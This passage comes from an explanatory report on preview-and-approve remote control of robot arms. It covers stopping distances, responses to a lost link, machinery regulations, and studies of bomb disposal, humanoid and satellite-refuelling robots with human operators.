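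An arm can run late without leaving the approved path. At 0.10 metres per second, an arm that is 0.1 seconds late is 10 millimetres behind its planned position. The software can tolerate this when a single arm is working in a room where nothing else moves, but if two arms cross the same space, one may arrive before the other has left.

Joint sensors cannot detect that the robot's base has slipped, so the measured angles can still match the planned ones while the hand closes beside the canister. The operator therefore needs a live camera picture beside the drawings of the planned and measured poses. Over a slow link, the software has to draw the planned pose for the moment the data left the robot. Otherwise, with a delay of half a second each way, an arm that is following the plan correctly at 0.10 metres per second appears to be five centimetres behind.

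Motor readings can reveal faults that the arm's position does not. If a canister weighs eight kilograms instead of the expected three, holding it 0.7 metres from the shoulder takes about 34 newton-metres of extra torque, so the robot can detect the difference and stop as soon as the canister leaves the floor. Motors can also overheat. While the MIT robot was cutting the wall at the 2015 finals, a sensor showed its wrist motor overheating. The operator had to halt the cut to let it cool, and Marion and colleagues write that the team then ran out of time for another attempt.

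For planned contact, the robot can move slowly towards the surface and brake when the measured force reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 newtons, and the arm and canister together resist with 5 newtons for every millimetre the arm travels after contact. The robot takes 0.02 seconds to react and then slows down at 0.5 metres per second squared. At an approach speed of 0.10 metres per second, the arm travels 2 millimetres before the force reaches the threshold, another 2 before the robot reacts and 10 while braking, so the force peaks at 70 newtons. At 0.01 metres per second, the arm travels 2.3 millimetres in total and the force peaks at 11.5 newtons. In this example, the approach speed affects the force on the canister more than the threshold does, and the preview should state both.

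### How far the arm travels before it stops

An operator's stop command takes effect only after the round-trip delay and the operator's reaction time. If $v$ is the speed, $d$ the round-trip delay, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration, the arm travels

$$s = v(d+t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second, with a one-second delay and a one-second reaction time, travels 20 centimetres before the stop command acts. Braking at 50 centimetres per second squared adds another centimetre. To stop within a 2-centimetre gap, the gripper could move at only about 1 centimetre per second, and at that speed a 70-centimetre reach would take more than a minute.

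A spoken command adds further delay. In the system that Lin and colleagues tested, speech recognition took 1.5 seconds. The operator's hands are busy steering two arms, so the operator controls the other two by voice. "Pause" suspends an arm, "retry" makes it look at the scene again and repeat the step, and "stop" halts both voice-controlled arms, clears their remaining steps and returns them to their initial positions. In tests designed to cause collisions, the operator prevented 90% of them, while the same system without supervision failed every time. The only failure under supervision came from a speech recognition error.

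If a single failure accounts for the missing 10%, there were ten tests, and one failure in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The operators also stood near the arms and presumably expected trouble. The tests show that voice can work as an extra way to interrupt a robot, and Lin and colleagues kept a physical emergency stop as the last resort. Returning to the initial position is a concern in a cluttered room, because someone who shouts "stop" has not approved that motion.

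The table adds the 1.5 seconds of speech recognition to the earlier example and compares both results with a sensor on the robot.

| What triggers the stop | Time before braking | Total travel at 0.10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's voice | 3.5 s | 36 cm |
| Operator's button | 2 s | 21 cm |
| Sensor on the robot | 0.02 s | 1.2 cm |

Any protection that has to act faster than the operator can respond over the link must run on the robot. This includes limits on speed, torque, force and tracking error, the checks on the approval, and the response to a lost link. The operator's stop button is still useful for faults that no sensor detects, such as the robot's hand moving towards the wrong valve, provided there is enough distance left to stop.

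### When the link drops

A robot that loses its connection to the operator partway through an approved motion can finish the motion, hold still or retreat. The MIT robot was walking when it lost its connection at the 2015 finals, and freezing in mid-stride could have made it fall. Everything needed to control it ran on its own computers, so it finished the planned steps and then stood balancing until the connection returned.

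| Response | Suits | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | A short motion that is unsafe to interrupt, such as a step or the last part of lowering a load | Something has changed that only the operator would have noticed |
| Hold | A stable robot in a harmless position | The arm is next to a heat source, the base is drifting, or the motors can't hold the load for long |
| Retreat | An empty hand with a clear way back | The gripper is attached to something, or a hose has fallen behind the arm |

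The right default response depends on the hazard and can change within one task. Holding still is usually fine while the arm approaches the canister, but once the canister hangs over an open tank, finishing the move to the nearest shelf may be safer. If the gripper is closed around a valve, retreating could wrench the pipe. The designer should choose a response for each part of the plan, and the preview should show it alongside the motion so that the operator approves both.

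The robot needs a timer to detect a lost link. If it waits two seconds for a missing signal, the arm in the example travels 20 centimetres. A much shorter timer stops the work at every brief radio dropout. When the link returns, the robot should not resume by itself, because the operator hasn't seen what happened during the gap.

### Three failures at the 2015 finals

On the first day, the MIT robot fell while getting out of the vehicle. A bug in the task sequence had left out a step between driving and getting out, so the program that worked the throttle with the robot's ankle stayed on. As a result, the ankle was in the wrong position when the foot moved from the pedal to the floor. The operators noticed and tried to correct it by hand, but the robot lost its balance as it stood up. The fall damaged its right arm, and the team had to skip the drill task that day.

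A preview of the stand-up motion might have shown the misplaced ankle if it started from the measured pose. It would not have shown that another program was still controlling the joint, which a check of the active controllers would have caught before the robot moved. The team had never seen the fault in its laboratory because it lacked the space to test driving and getting out in sequence. The team added the missing step for the second day, and the robot got out without trouble.

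The second fall came after the drill task. As the robot went to drop the drill, its plan turned the pelvis past 180 degrees. Software often writes angles from −180 to 180, so a turn from 179.5 to 180.5 degrees appears as a jump from 179.5 to −179.5. A controller that simply subtracts the two numbers finds an error of 359 degrees instead of one. The safe calculation is

$$e = \big((q_{\text{plan}} - q + 180) \bmod 360\big) - 180,$$

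which gives one degree. Marion and colleagues report that the bug made the control unstable and caused the fall, and that extensive randomised testing had not found it.

An ordinary animation could not have shown this fault, because a pelvis at 180 degrees looks the same as one at −180. A physics simulation could have shown the fall only if it ran the robot's real control software. A monitor on the robot would also have gotten the angle wrong if it used the same subtraction. The most direct remedy is to deliberately test motions that cross the 180-degree boundary, since random tests may rarely reach it.

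On the second day, an operator saw the robot's foot clip a block on the rubble course and ordered a recovery step, which the software planned immediately. The robot steadied itself, and the operator chose the next two footsteps by hand before restarting the automatic sequence. The course took 66 seconds longer than on the first day, partly because the team was more cautious.

Marion and colleagues don't say why the foot hit the block. If the planned foot path passed very close to the block, a preview that marked the gap could have warned the operator. If the block's model was a centimetre off or the foot strayed from its path, the preview would have looked fine. The robot got through because someone was watching the real motion and the software could plan a new step quickly. An arm controlled over a slow link would have to detect the contact itself.

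### Resuming after a stop

How a robot stops affects how easily it can continue. In a pause, the software can slow the whole motion evenly, so the arm comes to rest on the approved path. In an emergency stop, each joint may brake as hard as it can, and the arm may end up off the path. After a short pause on the path, the operator can reasonably continue under the same approval if it hasn't expired and the checks still pass.

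After a manual correction, the old approval no longer applies. Suppose the arm stops 60% of the way through a reach and the operator moves the hand four centimetres to the side. If the software then runs the remaining 40%, the hand first jumps four centimetres back to the planned path. The software should scan again, plan from the arm's current pose and request a new approval.

The operator also has to choose the right step to resume from. By default, Director retries a failed job from the beginning. This works for a job such as planning a reach, but repeating a half-finished motion would start it from the wrong pose, and repeating a completed grasp could open the hand. The screen should therefore list the conditions for each step, such as "gripper empty" or "canister on floor", and mark the steps whose conditions are currently met.

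Director lets the operator return to the automatic sequence after each motion. This helps safety as well as speed, because every manual step depends on someone who has just dealt with a fault and may be under pressure.

### What machinery rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive remains in force. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amends the regulation without changing its starting date. According to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the amendment is meant to align the regulation better with the EU AI Act.

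The regulation leaves out several kinds of robot that this method suits. It doesn't cover machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so it exempts a police bomb disposal robot, which the AI Act might still cover. It also excludes machinery installed on seagoing vessels and offshore units, and nuclear machinery if compliance could undermine the safety of the installation. It does cover a robot at an ordinary chemical plant.

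As the text stood in May 2026, it sets these requirements for stopping and restarting:

- The stop control has priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- After a normal stop, the machine cuts the energy to its motors. If it has to keep them powered, for instance to hold a load, it must monitor the stopped condition.
- The emergency stop works in every operating mode, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. It is a backup for other safeguards and can't replace them.
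- Losing or regaining the communication link must not create a hazard. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding.

The regulation also requires a remotely controlled mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if a validation signal fails to arrive within a set time. Read literally, this would be a poor rule for a walking robot in mid-stride. For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation allows a remote supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine must perform its safety functions itself even when following remote orders.

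Preview-and-approve control doesn't fit neatly into either category. Approving a motion resembles a remote start, but an operator who also sets goals and changes routes does more than the regulation allows a supervisor to do. A manufacturer of a mobile robot should determine early which rules apply. The regulation also calls for machines with varying levels of autonomy to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, where relevant. A preview is an obvious way to do this, but the regulation does not require the operator's approval.

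The international standard for industrial robots is more specific about stopping. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1:2025, which replaced the 2011 edition, has separate provisions for emergency, protective and normal stops, for restart interlocks, and for limits on stopping time and distance. A mandatory annex covers measuring stopping time and distance. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), or ISO 10218-2:2025, covers integrating robots into complete applications and work cells.

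Neither part applies to underwater, law enforcement, military or space robots. Of the settings where preview-and-approve control is most attractive, they therefore cover mainly industrial work at nuclear and chemical sites. A bomb disposal or underwater team can still measure its robot's stopping distances, and should do so with the heaviest load and the longest tool the robot will carry, because both can make the arm slower to stop.

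## Use in bomb disposal

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the work of finding, making safe and removing bombs and munitions. The robot's tasks are mostly ordinary ones, such as driving up to an object, looking at it from several sides, opening a door, lifting or moving a package, and holding a tool where the technician wants it. The technician decides how to deal with the device and uses the robot to carry out that decision from a distance.

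The alternative to a robot is a person in a blast suit. DSIAC's *Two Arms are Better Than One* says the suit weighs nearly 100 pounds (45 kilograms), is difficult to move in and may cause heat stress. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) reports that robots had already saved many lives in bomb disposal. They mainly scouted and delivered the charges that destroy a device, usually with a technician steering them directly.

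### What approval is worth near a device

The best reason for approving motions in advance is that a bump that sets off a bomb can't be undone. An operator steering the robot manually may not learn that its forearm is too low until the forearm touches the package. A preview shows the forearm's whole path before the robot moves. The preview helps less in the last few centimetres, where the robot's hand has to touch something and the outcome depends on forces.

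Unknown contents make those forces hard to predict. Suppose a four-kilogram package is 40 centimetres long and the robot holds it level by one end. If the weight is spread evenly, it puts a torque of about 8 newton-metres on the wrist. If almost all the weight is at the far end, the torque is nearly 16. The planner has to assume a torque, and the animation looks the same whichever value it uses.

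Clutter makes approval more useful but less reliable. In the footwell of a car or a pile of luggage, the arm could hit many things, so checking its path is worthwhile. But clutter also hides surfaces from the scanner, and a strap or cable may be too thin to appear in the point cloud.

Planning motions is useful when the radio link is poor. Johnston and colleagues at Autonomous Solutions, a company in Utah, call radio communication a constant problem in military settings and note that 3D points and still pictures need less capacity than video. For example, a scan of 100,000 points at 48 bits each is 4.8 million bits, which a link of one million bits per second could carry in about five seconds. After that, the operator needs only the robot's pose until the next scan. However, one of the company's robots still needed a link good enough for video, because its onboard computer drew the 3D view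 and sent it as a video stream in place of a camera picture.

Approval also takes time, and the device may go off while the operator is studying the screen. As in the earlier break-even rule, $p$ is the chance of a bad plan and $m$ the share of bad plans the operator misses. Let $q$ be the chance that a bad motion sets off the device, $r$ the chance per minute that the device goes off by itself, and $t$ the length of the check in minutes. If an explosion does the same damage either way, the check lowers the risk when

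$$p(1-m)q > rt.$$

In an invented example, 2% of a planner's plans are bad, the operator misses 40% of the bad ones, and a bad motion has a 10% chance of causing an explosion. Checking each plan lowers the chance of an explosion by 0.12 percentage points. A 15-second check is then worthwhile as long as $r$, the risk of an explosion from waiting, is below about 0.5% per minute, or about 25% over an hour. This suggests that only severe time pressure justifies skipping a short check. Time pressure is a better reason to speed up other steps, such as scanning and planning.

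### From single joints to a click

Operators traditionally control a bomb disposal arm with switches and joysticks that move one joint at a time, while watching camera pictures. This works on a simple arm, but even moving the hand in a straight line requires coordinating the joints. When the hand of the flat two-link arm from the earlier planning example is 0.7 metres from the shoulder, moving it directly away from the shoulder at five centimetres per second requires the elbow to straighten at about 10 degrees per second while the shoulder turns at about 4. Both speeds change as the arm extends.

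Johnston and colleagues took over this coordination with a mode they called "fly the gripper" for PackBot, a small tracked robot whose arm has five joints. The operator uses a joystick to set the gripper's velocity $v$, and the software computes the joint speeds:

$$\dot\theta = J^{+}v.$$

The matrix $J$ converts the joints' speeds into the gripper's speed for the arm's current posture, and $J^{+}$ does the reverse. This is still direct teleoperation, because the gripper moves as the operator moves the stick, but the operator no longer has to think about individual joints.

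The company then built three functions in which the operator marks a place or an object in a 3D model of the scene. With "click and go", the operator drives up to the object, captures the model, clicks on a point and presses a "go to" button, and the gripper moves there by itself. "Click and grasp" adds simple grasp planning so the robot can pick up the selected object, and a companion function puts the object down. With "drag for wire", the operator marks two points on the ground and the robot drags its gripper between them, which frees the operator to watch the video for a snagged wire or an object that moves.

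The "go to" button separates choosing a target from starting the motion, but Johnston and colleagues describe no animation of the planned path. An operator who presses it approves a destination without having seen where the elbow will go. A preview would be useful for "click and go" but much less so for "drag for wire", because the operator drags to find something that isn't in the scene model. During dragging, the operator's attention to the live picture and a limit on how hard the gripper can pull matter most.

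"Click and go" has another meaning in NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, which describes a Navy-funded project at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. The operator clicks on a target, and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can take control at any time. A ring of small cameras shows the robot's full surroundings, and a laser sensor at the front detects obstacles. The project automated driving but not arm work, and its description does not mention the operator approving the route before the robot sets off. A buyer comparing two "click and go" robots should therefore ask what moves after the click and what the operator sees before it moves.

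### A second arm

Having only one arm seriously limits a robot when the object it is handling can move. DSIAC quotes a US Army robotics specialist who lists unscrewing bottle caps, opening packages and unzipping backpacks as especially difficult and slow for one-armed robots. A second arm can steady the object while the first works on it. But two arms with seven joints each give the operator 14 joints to control, and switching from one to the next is impractically slow.

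The Joint Ground Robotics Enterprise, a US defence body, funded a two-armed prototype for the Advanced EOD Robotic System programme, which the US Navy leads. In *Recent Enhancements to Mobile Bimanual Robotic Teleoperation*, Tunstel, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) describe mounting it on a four-wheeled vehicle at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The torso had three joints and each arm had seven. The wrists were modular, so the team could attach hands from different manufacturers.

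Tunstel and colleagues listed three ways to control such a robot: moving every joint directly, controlling a smaller set of combined movements, and giving high-level commands that the robot carries out itself. They concentrated on improving human control. The operator wore a headset that showed stereo pictures from the robot's head. To move the robot, they either moved their own arms, which the robot copied, or used two joysticks that pushed back when the robot touched something. With either interface, the robot followed the operator's movements as they happened, so there was no finished plan to approve.

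### Optimus and learned task steps

Julie Shah's group at MIT used motion planning for Optimus, another two-armed robot. Its arms came from RE2, and it rode on a Husky, a wheeled vehicle that Clearpath Robotics originally intended for clearing land mines. In an article by Clearpath, Shah explains that the operator watches each motion in simulation and can "either confirm it's the right motion or fix it".

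The operators used Director, the interface from the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Its automatic sequences took experienced programmers a long time to write, which is a serious drawback when every call-out may be different. In *Hybrid learning for multi-step manipulation in collaborative robotics*, Pérez D'Arpino (2019) presented C-LEARN, a method that learns a multi-step task from a single human demonstration.

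C-LEARN stores the demonstration as keyframes, the important poses in the task, each with geometric constraints. To take a cylinder out of a box, one keyframe might put the hand beside the cylinder with the palm facing the cylinder's side, and another might put the hand 20 centimetres further along the cylinder's axis. When the objects are in new positions, a motion planner looks for joint angles that satisfy the same constraints. A skilled technician could in principle teach the robot a task without writing any code.

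In assisted planning on Optimus, the robot plans the motion from its current keyframe to the next and shows it to the operator as an animation. The operator can approve the motion, or reject it and set a goal pose by hand. After rejecting a motion, the operator can return to the robot's suggestions if the task still follows the learned order.

The method assumes slow motions in which momentum doesn't matter. It could represent a robot pulling a drawer open steadily, but not a bag swinging when the robot lifts it.

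### The study with expert operators

The best evidence on preview-and-approve control in this field comes from *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020), a controlled comparison on Optimus with 12 people who had practical experience of controlling remote robots. Six had EOD expertise, including three professional EOD technicians. The other six had operated MIT's robot during the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

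Everyone used four methods:

- direct teleoperation with camera views only, in which the operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms and the robot copied it;
- direct teleoperation with the same replica plus a live 3D view of the point cloud;
- manual goals, in which the operator placed the robot's virtual hands in Director, watched the planned motion and approved or rejected it;
- assisted planning, in which the robot suggested each motion and the operator watched it and approved or rejected it.

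There were three tasks. In the first, the robot picked up a cylinder with one arm and dropped it in a container. In the second, it held a box steady with one hand and pulled a cylinder out of it with the other. In the third, it opened a cabinet by a rope handle, then reached inside with its other arm and pressed a button to turn on a light. Each person completed two successful trials of each task with each method, so there were $12 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 288$ runs.

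Participants trained with each method immediately before the test, for as long as they needed, and had to complete a practice task without technical errors. The order of the methods varied between participants. During the tests, participants couldn't see the robot directly and relied on data from its own sensors.

The table compares assisted planning with the other three methods, using the figures in the paper's supplement. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods performed alike.

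| Measure | Against direct control, cameras only | Against direct control with 3D view | Against manual goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | no significant difference | no significant difference | shorter, p < 0.0001 |
| Unintended contact with the target object | less often, p = 0.0001 | less often, p = 0.0001 | less often, p = 0.0006 |
| Unintended contact with other objects | less often, p = 0.0478 | less often, p = 0.0038 | less often, p = 0.0021 |
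| Target object moved by mistake | less often, p = 0.0043 | less often, p = 0.0188 | no significant difference reported |
| Repeated attempts at a grasp | no significant difference reported | no significant difference reported | fewer, p = 0.0423 |
| Full grasp instead of a fingertip grasp | more likely, p = 0.0371 | no significant difference reported | no significant difference reported |
| Overall workload rating | lower in both groups | lower in both groups | lower in both groups |

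The main text gives the p-values for other objects as if they were for the target object. The conclusion is the same with either set, since all six values are below 0.05.

The paper shows the times only in charts. On average, direct teleoperation with cameras was the fastest method in every task. Assisted planning was second fastest in the two cylinder tasks. In the cabinet task, direct control with the 3D view was also slightly faster than assisted planning, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.63). Manual goals took significantly longer than every other method in all three tasks.

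Adding a 3D view to direct teleoperation slowed operators without significantly improving accuracy. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to adjust the view while both hands were on the replica arms. This problem is less likely with a planned motion, because the robot stands still while the operator rotates the view.

### The effect of expertise

The EOD group had mostly worked with simple robot arms, joysticks and 2D camera images, while the competition group already knew Director. With manual goals, the EOD group was significantly slower (p = 0.0035). The paper gives an "expected mean increase of 1.72" without a unit. The statistical model used a logarithmic scale, so this is probably a ratio, which would mean the EOD group took about 1.7 times as long.

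With assisted planning, the groups' times did not differ significantly (p = 0.39), and Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues call the method a "performance equalizer". The study gives good evidence that the gap between the groups depended on the method. But with only six people in each group, a moderate gap under assisted planning could have gone undetected.

The equalising effect also applies only to time. Across all methods, the competition group accidentally moved the target less often and needed fewer repeated grasps than the EOD group. The researchers found no significant evidence that the choice of method changed these differences. In bomb disposal, accidentally moving the target may matter more than taking a few extra seconds.

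The workload ratings reflect the same difference in background. The EOD group found manual goals the most demanding of the four methods, whereas the competition group found them the second least demanding. Both groups rated assisted planning the least demanding. An agency that gives technicians a Director-style interface without assisted planning may therefore make their work harder at first.

When the participants ranked the methods overall, the EOD group showed no significant preference between assisted planning and direct teleoperation with the 3D view. They liked the 3D view even though it had slowed them down. The competition group ranked assisted planning, manual goals and direct teleoperation with the 3D view about equally, and all three above direct teleoperation with cameras only.

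### What the study can't establish

A non-significant difference in time doesn't show that two methods are equally fast. Suppose assisted planning takes 1.05 times as long as direct control on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.30. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, but assisted planning could still take 30% longer. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is acceptable, perhaps 10%, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues describe the times as comparable but report no such test.

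The objects and the robot started in the same positions in every trial of a task. C-LEARN is meant to adapt to new positions, but the study was not designed to test that ability. The researchers also taught the robot the tasks in advance and gave every participant the same learned model. A technician who meets an unfamiliar container would have no suggestions to approve until someone had demonstrated a similar task.

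There is no sign that the researchers included deliberately bad suggestions, and they didn't measure how often operators rejected a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many faults the operators missed. If nearly all the suggestions were good, the low collision rate could be due mostly to the planner rather than the operators' approvals.

The better goals, computed from learned constraints, are a more likely cause of the improvement with assisted planning than the preview. Operators using manual goals also previewed and approved every motion, with the same motion planner and interface, but had significantly more collisions than with assisted planning. The paper reports no significant reduction in collisions with manual goals compared with direct control.

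The study's conditions also favored direct control. Four cameras sent live video at 15 frames per second, and the paper describes no added delay or radio failure. The replica arms were an unusually natural way to control 14 joints, and Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues acknowledge that robots in the field use switches and joysticks instead. Assisted planning might have compared better over a poor link or with ordinary controls, but the study doesn't measure this.

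### A humanoid bomb disposal test

NASA's Valkyrie humanoid attempted a longer sequence in tests for a US counter-terrorism office. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robot had to cross uneven blocks, pass through a gap about half a metre wide and open a car door. It then had to take out a bag representing a bomb and shut it in a containment vessel, a strong chamber for holding explosives. The robot had one hour and was not allowed to drop the bag, and the operator sat behind a curtain.

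The operator previewed planned footsteps and arm motions before sending them, and the software paused during the door opening to prompt the operator to say whether it was safe to continue. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

| Part of the task | Best complete run | Time the robot stood still in that run | Average of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the uneven ground | 99 | 42 | 132 |
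| Opening the car door | 210 | 90 | 288 |
| Taking the bag | 180 | 86 | 295 |
| Placing the bag on the vessel's tray | 214 | 92 | 298 |
| Pushing the tray in | 261 | 142 | 384 |
| Pressing the close button | 165 | 106 | 213 |
| Whole task, including parts not listed | 1,609 | 794 | 2,262 |

The robot stood still for 49% of its best run. Besides human approval, that time included waiting for plans, changing control modes, turning the camera view and positioning virtual markers. Planning the footsteps alone could take 10 to 40 seconds. The result shows how much time a cautious human-robot cycle can take, but even without pauses, the run would have taken more than 13 minutes.

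Ten runs ended in falls. Jorgensen and colleagues attribute six of them to wrong readings from force sensors in the feet, which no preview of the planned steps would have shown. In another case, the robot's stored map of the ground had drifted upwards, so the software planned footsteps in the air. The preview would have drawn those steps on the same faulty map, so they would have looked correct.

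In one failure, the plan included footsteps the robot had already taken. This fault was in principle visible before the robot moved, but the paper does not report whether the operator had a fair chance to notice it.

The remaining four runs ended because the robot's software stopped it when its motion departed too far from the plan, and the operator couldn't get it walking again. Jorgensen and colleagues think overriding the stop would usually have been safe when the foot was in free space, but they ended the runs to find the cause. An automatic stop may protect the package but strand the robot beside it, so a disposal team needs a way to recover the robot without sending someone in.

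### Robots on trial and in service

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested newer robots in a four-day trial. The Ministry of Defence's *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation*, online by February 2025, describes robot dogs that climbed stairs, opened doors "autonomously", inspected improvised bombs and fired tools at them to make them safe. Drones used AI to identify threats and watch the safety cordon. The companies involved were L3Harris, Marlborough Communications and AeroVironment, through its Tomahawk Robotics business.

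The Ministry of Defence reports that bomb disposal operators praised the technology, but it gives no success rates or times. It also doesn't say whether the robot showed the operator a planned motion and waited for approval before opening a door, or started as soon as the operator selected the door.

The British Army has since bought more robots. A defence minister told Parliament about the new medium-sized machines, according to UA.News' *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*, which relays a UK Defence Journal report. The article does not give the model or the control method. The army's teams answer more than 2,500 call-outs a year in the United Kingdom, so even a small delay per motion would add up to many hours of closed roads and evacuated buildings.

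These sources therefore don't show whether any robot now in British service uses preview-and-approve control, since press releases rarely describe an operator's screen. A purchaser can find out in a demonstration by selecting an object, taking both hands off the controls, and seeing whether the arm waits for approval.

Current research systems do not always show the operator a planned motion before the robot makes it. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes a system for Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, that is not specific to bomb disposal. The operator confirms the target, raises two fingers to select autonomous mode and closes a fist to start the grasp. The software steers the gripper around obstacles as it moves, so it can respond to changes, but the operator does not see a complete path before starting the grasp. The operator can take over at any time, for instance to turn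 a valve once the robot has gripped it.

### Moving a suspicious package

Suppose a box with a carrying handle stands on the floor beside a row of lockers, and a containment vessel with an open tray is six metres away. The technician in charge has decided that the robot may move the box. The robot has wheels, one working arm, a camera on its wrist and a second camera on a mast. The operator has to answer nine prompts:

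1. The robot shows its route to a stopping point two metres from the box. The operator should refuse it if the route crosses a cable, or ground that the scanner hasn't measured.
2. The software fits an object model to the box and marks a grip on the handle. The operator should refuse the fit if a side view shows the model standing away from the measured points, or if the model covers the box and a neighbouring bag together.
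3. The arm will move its wrist camera around the box for a closer look. The operator should refuse the motion if the elbow swings over the box or if the camera comes closer than it needs to.
4. The hand will approach the handle and stop ten centimetres short. The operator should refuse the approach if the live picture shows anything in the arm's path that is missing from the scene model.
5. The fingers will close on the handle. The operator should refuse this if the fingers would touch the box itself, or if the wrist camera shows the handle somewhere other than in the preview.
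6. The arm will lift the box by two centimetres and stop. The operator should refuse the lift if the screen doesn't state the heaviest load the plan allows, or if something appears to connect the box to the floor or the lockers.
7. The robot will carry the box to the vessel. The operator should refuse the plan if the preview shows an empty hand, because the software would then have checked the arm for collisions but not the box.
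8. The arm will lower the box onto the tray. The operator should refuse this if the plan's response to a lost link is to open the hand, or if the box would overlap the tray's edge.
9. The fingers will open and the arm will withdraw. The operator should refuse the release if the box is leaning, or if a finger is still inside the handle on the way out.

At the fourth prompt, the preview shows a clear path, but the mast camera shows a thin strap that the scanner missed, hanging from a locker door where the forearm will pass. The operator rejects the plan and marks the strap as an obstacle with a wide margin, and the planner returns a route from the other side. The operator then checks the whole new route, including the elbow's path, instead of looking only at the strap.

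The sixth prompt covers only a tiny lift because nobody knows what the box weighs. If the plan allows for up to six kilograms and the motors need more torque than that load would require, the robot stops by itself. The operator can then lower the box or change the plan. If the operator had approved the lift and the carry together, the robot might have detected the excess weight only on the way to the vessel.

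At 15 seconds each, nine checks take two and a quarter minutes, and the refusal adds another plan and another check. Using the detection figures from the earlier example, in which 1.2% of the executed plans are bad, the chance of at least one bad motion in nine is

$$1-0.988^9 \approx 10\%.$$

The better planner in that example lets through 0.28%, so the chance is about 2.5%. Many of those bad motions would do no harm, but the operator can't know in advance which ones. The technician should therefore keep the cordon in place until the vessel is closed, even if every approval so far has gone well.

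## Use in space, under water, and at nuclear and chemical sites

A bomb disposal operator is usually close enough to the robot to get live video. An operator whose robot is working on a satellite or the seabed may see pictures that are several seconds old and has to rely much more on the scene model. At nuclear and chemical sites the link is often good, but a spill can cost far more than the robot.

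### Refuelling a satellite

Few satellites in low orbit have fittings meant for a robot. To refuel one without them, a robot has to cut away insulation, fetch a nozzle from a tool holder and push it into the fuel valve. *Teleoperation and Visualization Interfaces for Remote Intervention in Space* (Kazanzides, Vagvolgyi and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten years of work on this problem at Johns Hopkins University. With the team's Interactive Planning and Supervised Execution system (IPSE), an operator on the ground plans a motion in a virtual scene, previews it there, and then sends it to the robot. The test task came from OSAM-1, a refuelling mission that NASA cancelled in 2024, and all the results come from mock-ups on the ground.

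To build the scene model, the robot photographs the satellite from different positions with its tool camera. A person marks recognisable features in the pictures, and the software uses the marks to align a stored model of the satellite. Soft insulation has no reliable stored model, so the person marks the same points in at least two pictures and the software triangulates their positions. The system also projects the delayed video onto the 3D model. If the model is out of place, its edges don't line up with those in the video, which gives the operator some of the independent evidence that an ordinary preview lacks.

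A plan in IPSE is a chain of waypoints. For each one, the operator can ask for a straight line, any collision-free path, or the path they dragged the marker along. The planner marks a motion as invalid if it can't avoid a collision. After watching the preview, the operator can send the whole plan or use a "Step" function to send only the part before a chosen time. For example, the operator can approve 10 seconds of a 40-second reach, check the camera, and then approve more.

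IPSE calculates positions but not forces, so its preview shows a nozzle sliding into a valve even if the real one would jam.

Six people with experience of remote operation tested the system with a delay of several seconds. They picked up a magnetic tool and inserted it at least three centimetres into a pipe that was 2.13 millimetres wider than the tool. Each person did the task once with each of three interfaces: a conventional console, IPSE with a mouse and keyboard, and IPSE on the 3D console of a surgical robot.

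| Measure | Conventional console | IPSE, mouse and keyboard | IPSE, 3D console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool pickup: full success, partial, failure | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Insertion: full success, partial, failure | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Average time, pickup | 11 min 31 s | 6 min 34 s | 10 min 59 s |
| Average time, insertion | 17 min 35 s | 12 min 18 s | 30 min 22 s |
| Difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

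IPSE with a mouse and keyboard had the best results in every row, but six people are too few to establish a difference in failures. If two failures were distributed at random among the 12 insertions with the conventional console and the mouse version, both would occur with the conventional console 23% of the time. The conventional console also had a simple preview, a yellow ring that showed where the tool would stop. The study therefore compares a preview of the whole path with a preview of the destination, and doesn't show how either compares with no preview.

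Four of the five failures happened because the robot hit something and knocked the tool off its magnets. In three of them it hit the tool holder, which was missing from the scene model, although the operators had seen it beforehand. Kazanzides and colleagues suspect that operators expected the virtual scene or the collision checker to reveal every collision. If so, the preview made them less careful about the holder.

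### A headset and a better tool holder

Operators may have done poorly with the 3D console because they couldn't enter exact distances on it and had to leave it to see the projected video while the robot moved. In *A Virtual Reality Planning Environment for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation* (2023), Pryor, Wang and colleagues tested a virtual reality headset that removed both limitations. It shows the robot's last reported pose alongside the planned motion and has a time slider.

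Nine operators did the refuelling task with a five-second delay, once with the headset and once with the mouse and keyboard. All 18 attempts succeeded. The average workload score was 2.39 with the headset and 3.21 with the mouse and keyboard (p = 0.070), and operators rated the task as easier with the headset (p = 0.081). They were also 22% faster at picking up the tool and 25% faster at inserting it with the headset, but these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.242 and 0.214).

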